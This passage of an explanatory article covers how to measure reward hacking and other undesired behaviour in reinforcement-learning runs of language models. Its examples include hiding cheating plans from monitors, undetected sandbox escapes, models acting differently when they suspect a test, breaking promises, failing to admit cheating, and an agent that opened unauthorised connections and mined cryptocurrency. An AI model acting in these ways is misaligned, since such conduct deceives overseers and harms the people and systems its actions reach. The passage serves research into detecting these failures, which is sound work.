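$$p_{t+1}-p_t\approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,s)=\eta\,p_t(1-p_t)\,(\bar A_{\text{with}}-\bar A_{\text{without}})$$

The last two terms are the average advantages of rollouts with and without the behaviour. If the average is higher for rollouts with the behaviour, the behaviour should spread. *HarnessMDP* (2026) uses the same exponential weights and proves that the reweighting cannot lower a quantity's overall average if its average at a given advantage never falls as the advantage rises.

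The tester should use advantages calculated within each prompt, because raw rewards can be misleading when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is always honest on easy problems, where it earns 0.9. On an equal number of hard problems, it cheats half the time, earning 0.5 when it cheats and 0.1 when it is honest. Honest answers then average 0.63 and cheating only 0.5, even though cheating earns far more on every problem where the model tries it.

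A new strategy can change the sign of the covariance between a behaviour and reward. Suppose honest answers make up 90% of rollouts and earn an average reward of 0.2, a clumsy hack makes up 9.9% and earns 0, and a competent hack makes up 0.1% and earns 1. Hacks as a group earn an average of 0.01, so the covariance between hacking and reward is negative and hacking declines. Among the hacks, however, the competent version is replacing the clumsy one. Under the replicator equation, hacking falls to 6.7% of rollouts at time 3.2, when one hack in five is competent and the average reward for hacks reaches 0.2. The covariance then becomes positive, and by time 10 hacking makes up 77% of rollouts. The covariance for the competent hack alone would have been positive from the start. It therefore helps to read the highest-scoring examples of an undesired behaviour separately, even if the behaviour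 as a whole is declining.

Soubki and colleagues tested the exact version on language models. They sampled answers from one checkpoint, divided each answer's probability under the next checkpoint by its probability under the current one, and took the covariance of that ratio with the behaviour. In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint suggesting an answer, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, did not. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Across these conditions, the covariances summed over 100 updates matched the measured change in hint-following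 to within 0.033.

They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 GRPO steps on word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The features levelled off around steps 3 to 5, while correctness kept improving. For single updates, the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

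The exact formula uses the probabilities after the update, so it accounts for a change that has already happened rather than forecasting one, and Soubki and colleagues present it that way. The version with advantages predicts one step ahead, but only approximately, because it leaves out carry-over from other prompts and the slower growth of rare actions under the ordinary policy gradient. GRPO also usually clips large changes in a token's probability. Jin and colleagues explain that the upper limit holds back rare tokens with positive advantages, so a rare but high-reward hack may spread more slowly than its covariance suggests. A strategy that the policy has never sampled contributes nothing to the covariance.

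### 7. Put the behaviour back

A low rate may persist because the reward suppresses the behaviour or because the model hardly ever tries it. A tester can tell these cases apart by fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint on a few examples of the behaviour until it appears in, say, 30% of rollouts, then resuming the original reinforcement learning.

If the rate returns to its old level, the reward is keeping it there, and the change in log-odds per step measures how strongly. For example, a fall from 30% to 5% over 200 steps lowers the log-odds by 2.1, or about 0.01 per step. If the rate stays near 30%, the reward is roughly neutral and the old rate mostly reflected earlier training, as with the preference for cheese that survived reinforcement learning on unrelated prompts. If the rate climbs, the reward favoured the behaviour all along. Khalifa and colleagues ran a test close to this one when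 they fine-tuned models on a small share of hacks before reinforcement learning.

The result can depend on how often the model shows the undesired behaviour when training starts. At a starting rate of 99.9%, training would rarely have an honest answer to reinforce, while at 1% the behaviour may disappear by chance. Running the test from two starting rates, such as 5% and 30%, can also reveal a threshold below which the behaviour dies out and above which it spreads.

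Fine-tuning changes more than the intended behaviour, so the tester needs a control copy of the model that has had the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless examples. Even with a control, the behaviour taught by fine-tuning may differ from the one the model would discover itself. If the examples show a clumsy hack and training removes it, that is no evidence about whether training would remove a competent one.

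### Behaviour too rare to count

Direct counting becomes impractical for very rare behaviour. If one answer in 100,000 contains a hack, a tester needs about a million answers to find ten. *Importance sampling* makes the rare event common and then corrects for the interference. EleutherAI, a research group, tried this on a reasoning model, on the assumption that the model would usually think about an exploit before using it. The procedure was as follows:

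1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the "donor", on exploits without any written reasoning.
2. Let the donor solve problems with reasoning and keep the reasoning that led to exploits.
3. Place the first few words of that reasoning at the start of the original model's own reasoning (a *prefill*), and let the original model continue.
4. Record whether the answer contains an exploit, and weight each exploit by how much less likely the original model was to write those opening words than the donor.

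The estimated exploit rate from m attempts is

$$\hat P(\text{exploit})=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt i contains an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability of the prefill under the original model and $q(y_i)$ its probability under the donor. Suppose the original model would write a certain opening once in 10 million attempts and the donor once in 1,000. Each exploit that follows has a weight of 0.0001. If a fifth of the continuations contain exploits, the estimate is 0.002%.

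A good prefill is one that the original model might plausibly write and that often leads to an exploit. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8, or about 1 in 7 million, and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average log-probability of −28.8, or about 1 in 3 trillion, and led to exploits 0.5% of the time.

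EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct counts at eight checkpoints of GPT-OSS-20B, using up to 64 answers per problem:

| Checkpoint (training step) | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

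The early estimates were between about 60 and 100,000 times too low because the prefills could only reproduce deliberate exploits, and early exploits looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of the exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later estimates exceeded 100%, which is possible because a few large weights can dominate the sum. This kind of estimate therefore cannot show that a run is safe.

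The trend in the early estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict whether a type of exploit would later exceed 10%. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a case that exceeded 10% had a steeper slope than one that did not. The AUC was 0.90 with checkpoints up to about step 5, and 1.00 with checkpoints up to about step 14. With Claude's prefills, it was 0.27 and then 0.52, no better than guessing.

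This test was easy and had only 16 cases. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish models with exploit training from models without it. That training also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, which gave a smoother learning curve. It is still unknown whether the slope can predict hacking within a single reinforcement-learning run.

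Detector errors also limit how accurately rare behaviour can be counted. In related reinforcement-learning experiments, EleutherAI counted an answer as a hack if it passed a weak checker but failed a strict one. Many of these "hacks" were honest attempts with bugs that the weak checker missed. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest answers, a true hack rate of 0.1% can't be identified without reading the flagged answers.

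### One invented run, from first reading to verdict

Suppose engineers train a coding model with GRPO for 800 steps at a constant learning rate, using 256 rollouts per step in groups of 16. The undesired behaviour is rewriting the tests. Each time they measure it, they sample one answer to each of the same 1,000 problems.

| Step | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

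The curve looks like an early spike followed by convergence at 3%. The engineers take it through the seven steps.

1. **Exploration.** The greedy rate falls from 18% at step 200 to 2.2% at step 800. The decline is therefore more than a change in how varied the answers are.
2. **Paired items.** Between steps 200 and 800, 195 problems stop showing the behaviour and 15 start, so the decline is far too large to be chance. Between steps 600 and 800, 11 stop and 12 start, which gives a p-value of 1. The interval at step 800 is 2.1–4.3%.
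3. **Seeds.** Five runs end at 2.4%, 2.9%, 3.0%, 3.1% and 3.5%. Their standard deviation is 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 points expected from test noise alone. Up to 45% of runs could still end differently.
4. **Trend.** Fifteen extra readings between steps 500 and 800 form three blocks that average 3.1%, 2.9% and 3.0%. The best change point does no better than the best one in 680 of 1,000 simulated flat series.
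5. **Extension.** The engineers continue all five runs to step 1,600. The original run reads 3.1%, and the others stay between 2.5% and 3.4%.
6. **Advantages.** The engineers sort the original run's 12,800 training rollouts from steps 1,551 to 1,600 by type of rewriting:

| Type of rollout | Number | Share | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting that fails | 372 | 2.9% | −0.03 |
| Rewriting that passes | 26 | 0.2% | +3.8 |

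All the rewriting occurs on the quarter of problems that the model never solves honestly. Failed rewriting earns as little there as a failed honest attempt, so training barely changes its rate. A successful rewrite is usually the only rollout in its group to earn a reward. Successful rewriting appeared once in the 12,800 rollouts before step 800 and 26 times in the latest 12,800. If it keeps growing, the GRPO formula predicts that it will reach half of the rollouts on the unsolved problems at around step 1,800, while the replicator equation predicts around step 2,800. Both estimates are rough because the starting count is a single rollout. The other four runs contain no successful rewriting.

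7. **Reinstatement.** The engineers fine-tune one copy until it uses the failing kind in 30% of rollouts, and 200 steps of reinforcement learning bring that down to 4%. They fine-tune another copy to use the successful kind in 5%, and about 110 steps raise it to 24%, nearly every rollout on the unsolved problems. A control copy stays at 3%.

The engineers should report that failed rewriting has converged at about 3%, to within 1 percentage point over 800 further steps at a constant learning rate. The total rate of rewriting has been flat for 1,000 steps but is still transient, because a version of rewriting that earns full reward is already spreading in one run out of five and would spread in the others if it appeared there.

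## When the measured rate falls but the behaviour does not

Tests for convergence use measured rates, so a detector that misses more and more cases can make a run pass all of them. The detector may be a program, a language model or a person. If u is the true rate of undesired behaviour, d the share of real cases that the detector flags (its *detection rate*) and f the share of harmless rollouts that it flags by mistake (its *false-alarm rate*), the measured rate is

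$$o = u\,d + (1-u)\,f$$

Suppose a language model rewrites the tests in 20% of its rollouts, and the detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other rollouts. The measured rate is 18.8%. After further training, the model rewrites the tests just as often but stops mentioning it in code comments, so the detector catches only 45% of cases. The measured rate drops to 9.8%. If the model had instead rewritten the tests half as often, with the detector still catching 90% of cases, the measured rate would have been 9.9%.

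The model may also behave better in the evaluation than in ordinary use. If it recognises two-thirds of the evaluation scenarios as artificial, and rewrites the tests in 5% of those and 20% of the rest, its true rate within the evaluation is 10%, and the detector again reports 9.9%.

| What changed | True rate in use | True rate in the test | Detection rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
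| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 90% | 18.8% |
| The behaviour became rarer | 10% | 10% | 90% | 9.9% |
| The detector catches less | 20% | 20% | 45% | 9.8% |
| The model recognises the test | 20% | 10% | 90% | 9.9% |

With 1,000 test items, all three declines would be statistically significant, and they might well recur with further seeds. To choose between the explanations, we need separate evidence about the detector and about how the model responds to being tested.

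### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

When reasoning models cheat, they often write out the plan first. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically use one advanced model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model for writing out plans to cheat can teach it to leave them out of its reasoning while it continues to cheat.

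Suppose an open hack and a silent one earn the same reward, and a penalty $c$ then applies only to the open one. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of silent to open hacks grows in proportion to $e^{ct}$. The penalty does not lower the reward for silent hacks relative to honest answers. If the tester identified hacks from the reasoning, comparing the average advantages of hacks and honest answers would not reveal the problem either, because the silent hacks would count as honest answers.

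Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for hacking had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so its figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

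A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others, would therefore have detected 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, its count would have fallen by about 10%. Counting hacking-related terms would have been much more misleading, since these fell by 61%. The model must also have used fewer of these terms in the hacks it still mentioned, or in rollouts without a hack.

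Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden and so could not be penalised. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. The 26% increase is a less certain measure of hacking, because features associated with hacking can also appear in honest solutions.

thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage from the same report stating that Google avoids training directly against its monitors. This policy removes one reason for the detection rate to fall, but leaves others.

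### Detectors that weaken without a penalty

A model that can do more of its thinking without writing it down gives a monitor less to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests of advanced models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in these tests that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes.

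AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. A count of alarms alone would have been lower both because the model often refused and because some of its escapes went undetected.

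These results compare different models and do not follow one model through training. AISI also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Even so, a monitor that worked well on an early checkpoint may work less well on a later, more capable one.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes another AISI study, in which five leading models each made 475 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models both identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning about the step where they cheated.

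### Behaviour that depends on what the grader seems to want

A perfect detector could still give a misleading rate if the model behaves well only where it expects good behaviour to earn reward. The o3 checkpoints that increasingly followed the grader's wishes in coding tasks show how this could happen. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI and Apollo Research paper that reported this result, also tested whether the checkpoints' honesty depended on what they believed about the grader. The checkpoints came from a training run that included no safety training.

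The researchers again used synthetic documents, because a model may suspect a trick if the prompt states what its grader wants. For one copy of each checkpoint, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

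In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the share of about 300 attempts per condition in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents described the grader as rewarding | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
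| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. At the late checkpoint, it multiplied them by about 68. In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap between the copies was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

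A single average can hide this change completely. Suppose the model believes in a share w of test scenarios that the grader rewards finishing the task, and believes in the rest that it rewards honesty. If it responds to each belief as the fine-tuned copies did, its rates of broken promises are

$$u_{\text{early}}=0.24+0.16\,w,\qquad u_{\text{late}}=0.09+0.78\,w$$

When w is about 0.24, both checkpoints break the promise in 28% of attempts, so a tester would see no change. If every scenario suggests that the grader rewards honesty, the rate falls from 24% at the early checkpoint to 9% at the late one, which looks like an improvement. In use, the late checkpoint could still break 87% of its promises wherever it inferred that only finishing the task counted.

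This calculation goes beyond the experiment, in which each copy received one belief and kept it. The documents also affected behaviour in general. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate well below its level before fine-tuning, probably because they drew attention to honesty. At the late checkpoint, the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task barely changed the rate, so the model may already have been acting as if it had such a grader.

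To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. It also found a larger preference for the grader in a version of the model that other researchers had trained to hack than in the ordinary version, with average gaps of 86 and 33 percentage points respectively. The increase between the early and late o3 checkpoints is therefore probably real.

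### When a model suspects a test

Models also form beliefs about whether they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching, so suspicion can lower the detection rate as well as change the behaviour.

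A model can think it is being tested and still act as it would elsewhere, so Anthropic looks for signs inside the network that this belief influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found these signs in 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the published results contain little about whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rate.

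Tests can overstate undesired behaviour as well as understate it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often engage in *metagaming*, which means reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the story of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about what a test measures may help explain this. For example, a model that believes it is in a test of skill might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. The tests were still useful for comparing models, since those that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

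A dispute over a 2026 incident shows how hard it can be to explain a decline. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

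*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acts. Its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%, and that of the smaller o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected these results. For test recognition to explain o3's whole decline, with the model still acting covertly in 13% of the scenarios it took to be real, it would have had to recognise at least 97% of all the scenarios as tests and never act covertly in those. That is a demanding condition, so at least part of the decline is probably real. But the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 suggests that a more recent model can suspect a test in nearly every scenario.

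### Evidence that a decline is real

The clearest declines come from settings where a program records the behaviour itself. In the island gridworld, the simulator registers every step into the water with no false alarms, and the small agent has no concept of a test, so the fall in accidents is real. The recovery of honesty in the Datalog experiment is similarly well supported, because the researchers knew which puzzles were underivable. A real decline can still be temporary, as when the models in the test-rewriting experiment attempted the tasks honestly for about 15 steps.

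If a judge has to interpret the behaviour, people can read a random sample of the rollouts that it did not flag. In the opening example, if the detection rate has halved, about 12 in every 100 unflagged rollouts are missed cases of rewriting. If the behaviour has become rarer, only about 1 in 100 is. A sample of 100 would therefore usually distinguish these two explanations. Once the readers have estimated d and f, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

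$$u=\frac{o-f}{d-f}$$

With a measured rate of 9.8%, a detection rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the corrected rate is 20%. The sample used to estimate the detection rate has to come from the checkpoint under test. The detector might catch 90% of hacks from an earlier checkpoint, because the model's output still mentioned them explicitly.

Good behaviour in a test looks the same whether or not the model recognised the test, so reading more rollouts does not reveal which happened. To find out, testers can compare the test rate with the rate in ordinary use, or change the cues that make a scenario look artificial while keeping the choice the same. They can also change the model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did. A decline is much more convincing if the rate stays low when the model believes that the grader rewards misconduct, which it did not for the late o3 checkpoint.

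The evidence for a decline in OLMo-3-7B-Think is weaker, because the second judge counted almost none of its answers as instrumental. The decline was also measured on 76 written scenarios, which later checkpoints may have become better at recognising as tests.

Low rates in the newest commercial models need the same checks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. If the detector missed half of Astra's hacks and raised no false alarms, Astra's true rate in those scenarios would be 1.6%. Its rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower, depending on how often it recognised the scenarios as tests and what it inferred they were measuring.

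## Harm during training and the rate at the end

A rate of undesired actions can fall to zero while their total number grows without limit. Once the Q-learning agent in Cliff Walking has learned the route along the edge, each crossing takes it past eleven points where a quarter of random moves end in a fall. If ε is 1/k in the kth rollout, the expected number of falls in that rollout is about 11/4k, or 2.75/k, ignoring detours and repeated crossings. If the agent has learned the route by rollout K, the expected number of falls from then until rollout N is about

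$$\sum_{k=K+1}^{N}\frac{2.75}{k}\approx 2.75\,\ln\frac{N}{K}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of rollouts adds about 6.3 falls. The table compares this schedule with a constant ε and with one that fades faster, counting falls after rollout 100:

| Exploration in rollout k | By rollout 1,000 | By rollout 10,000 | By rollout 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | about 290 | about 3,200 | about 320,000 |
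| ε = 1/k | 6.3 | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| ε = 1/k² | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The policy rate is zero in all three rows. With ε = 1/k, the training rate also goes to zero, and the total number of falls grows so slowly that reaching 100 would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ rollouts. That may be acceptable if a fall does little damage. If a single fall destroys an expensive robot, the 99.8% chance of at least one fall between rollouts 100 and 1,000 matters more.

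The last schedule keeps the expected total below 0.03, but it fades too fast for the convergence proof of Singh and colleagues to apply.

### Regret

*Regret* is the total reward that a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(N)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(V^{*}-V_k\big)$$

Here V* is the expected reward of the best policy in one rollout, and $V_k$ is the learner's expected reward in rollout k. A fall from the edge loses about 106 points. Between rollouts 100 and 10,000, falls therefore add about 1,300 points of regret when ε is 1/k, and about 340,000 when it stays at 0.1. In the first case the average regret per rollout goes to zero, while in the second it settles at about 34 points.

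Low regret does not imply few accidents. An agent that always walks one row further from the cliff, also with ε = 1/k, loses 2 points per rollout by taking the detour, or about 20,000 points over the same period. Its regret is therefore many times higher than that of the agent on the edge, but it should fall only about once, compared with about 13 times. Regret also excludes any harm that the reward leaves out. The gardening agent with a bucket over its head earns nearly all the reward available, so its regret is almost zero.

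### Whether accidents in training should count

Some researchers judge only the finished policy, because a crash in a simulator injures nobody and gives the agent information it would otherwise lack. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2022, does not cover safe exploration during training. The argument is stronger for offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from recorded data and takes no actions during training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the standard protocol in that field, under which a policy counts as safe if its average cost over the evaluation rollouts stays within the limit.

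Others want to count every violation, because some training affects the real world. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected the difficulty of simulating people to push training into the real world, where a robot could injure someone or a question-answering system could give false advice in a medical emergency. They accepted that accidents in a simulator are usually no cause for concern. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of their work, gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having any.

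This has also become a practical concern for language models, whose training tasks usually run in sandboxes that may be connected to real systems. OpenAI used to give some sandboxes access to an internal service from which models could install software. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* reports that in September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment without internet access found a way to send queries to an outside service. The monitoring system detected this, but the automatic shutdown failed and engineers had to stop the run by hand. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, OpenAI's models also interacted with several Australian government services during training and evaluation.

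How much the training record matters depends on where the harm occurs and how often people will use the finished system. The expected total harm is

$$H = N\,\bar u\,h_{\text{train}} + M\,u_{\text{final}}\,h_{\text{use}}$$

N is the number of training rollouts, ū the average violation rate during training, M the number of uses after release, $u_{\text{final}}$ the violation rate in those uses, and each h the average harm per violation. In a perfectly isolated simulator, $h_{\text{train}}$ is zero, so only the finished policy's violations cause harm.

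Suppose instead that violations do equal harm in training and in use. A million training rollouts with an average violation rate of 5% produce 50,000 violations. A chatbot that then answers a billion requests at a final rate of 0.1% will produce another million violations, so the final rate matters more. A delivery robot that makes 10,000 trips at the same rate will add only about 10, so almost all the harm happens during training. The averages in the formula don't show how severe the worst event was, so a developer should report any irreversible accident separately.

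### What Safety Gym measured

Safety Gym is a set of simulated worlds in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Eighteen of its environments have safety constraints. By default, the program records a cost of 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction. Ray and colleagues recommended three measures: the reward of the final policy, its cost, and the *cost rate* over the whole of training,

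$$\rho=\frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" treats the cost rate as a measure of regret about safety. The rate covers everything the agent does during training, including accidents while exploring, but not separate test runs. The paper still ranks agents by their final policies first, placing any agent whose final policy breaks the cost limit below every agent whose final policy keeps it. Among agents that keep the limit, one beats another if it does better on either reward or cost rate and no worse on the other.

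In their experiments, costs above the limit of 25 per rollout were, on average, only 2.6% as large for PPO-Lagrangian's final policies as for ordinary PPO's. Its cost rate, however, was 24.5% of PPO's. Early harm doesn't account for the whole gap between these two percentages, because the first includes only costs above the limit, while the second includes every cost. PPO-Lagrangian also earned only 24% as much reward as PPO.

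Ray and colleagues warn that a much longer run can "average away" harm from early in training. For example, an agent might take unsafe steps 20% of the time for its first 100,000 steps and 1% of the time afterwards. A cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step rollout corresponds to a cost rate of 2.5%.

| Length of run | Unsafe steps | Cost rate | Within the limit on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps | 29,000 | 2.9% | no |
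| 10 million steps | 119,000 | 1.2% | yes |

The longer run passes, although it contains four times as many unsafe steps. A report on training should therefore give the total as well as the rate.

Ray and colleagues also point out that standard methods that learn without a model of the environment or a store of past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them. This resembles the continuing falls at the cliff, but with neural networks, and it suggests that better memory could reduce accidents during training.

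### What newer benchmarks report

Many later comparisons of safe reinforcement learning report only the final policy's reward and cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, do this in their main tables but also measure violations during training in an appendix. Their benchmark has eight tasks for simulated robots, each with three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, usually with ten seeds, and called the final policy safe if its average cost over 128 rollouts was below 25. For four methods at the easiest level, they also calculated the *cumulative violation*:

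$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_{0}^{T}\max\big(C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

C(t) is the average cost of a rollout when the researchers evaluate the policy after t steps, d is the limit and T is the length of training. A value of 0.5 means that the excess over the limit, averaged over the whole run, was half the limit.

This measure can detect oscillation that the cost rate doesn't show. A policy whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 for equal periods has the same cost rate as a policy with a constant cost of 25, but its cumulative violation is 0.5, while the constant policy's is zero. However, a policy with a constant cost of 24 also has a cumulative violation of zero, no matter how many unsafe steps it takes in total. Because C(t) comes from evaluations, the measure can also miss accidents caused by exploration.

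P3O, which increases a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, produced the safe final policy with the highest reward in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method. It also violated the limit most during training. On a task where a humanoid robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's average excess cost during training was larger than the cost limit itself, though its final policy complied.

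On the humanoid task, three of the four methods exceeded the limit during training, and all four complied at the end. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, stayed within the limit throughout, but it barely learned the task, so its compliance is not impressive. PPO-Lagrangian with PID control violated the limit less during training than the plain version on every task where either did, although Tomilin and colleagues found only a small gap between the two versions' final results. Damping the oscillation can therefore prevent harm that a comparison of finished policies would not reveal.

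Some methods reduce violations during training without making the final policy worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested safety filters on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Sufficiently permissive filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the agents performed at least as well as those trained with standard constrained methods. An agent trained this way may still need the filter after release.

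### One long violation or many short ones

Two rollouts with the same total cost can involve very different risks. Suppose one robot enters a hot area and stays for 20 steps, while another touches the edge of such an area 20 separate times, for one step each. Both have a total cost of 20, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 20 for the first robot and 1 for the second. *Expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC) is the average of this longest run over rollouts. A policy whose longest runs in three rollouts are 20, 4 and 0 steps has an EMCC of 8.

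EMCC is useful when damage builds up with continuous exposure, as it does with heat, or when a long violation shows that the agent cannot recover from a mistake. It is a poor measure of harm when each new contact does separate damage. If the robots were knocking over vases, 20 brief collisions could break 20 vases, while one long collision might break only one. Testers should therefore use EMCC alongside the total cost, and they still need to know what each violation did.

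### Intermittent violations while training ROME

Training the language-model agent ROME caused real security incidents that did not appear in its training curves. According to the developers' report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The developers at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker.

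The violations recurred intermittently in multiple runs, "with no clear temporal pattern". The developers compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training records and found that the unusual traffic coincided with rollouts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware for cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

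The developers' account of the incident does not fit an early spike, because nothing in it suggests that violations were concentrated near the start of training and then declined. It also gives no counts or training steps, so it does not establish a converged rate, which would require the number of violations, the number of rollouts in which they could have occurred, and a period over which their ratio stayed stable. In one of OpenAI's runs, by contrast, probing increased over the part of training that OpenAI described.

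However, a constant rate can also produce an irregular pattern. If one rollout in 100,000 caused a violation and the agent made 10,000 rollouts a day, violations would be about ten days apart on average, but some would come close together and others weeks apart. The rate could also depend on which tasks the agent received. To distinguish these possibilities, developers would need to record every violation with its task, checkpoint and the number of rollouts since the previous violation.

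An ordinary safety test would almost certainly find no violations at a rate that low. The reward curve would not show them either, because the reward did not measure them. The firewall detected violations because it monitored real effects on the network, but it could detect only those that produced suspicious traffic. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the developers later tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

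### Harmful acts in constructed training runs

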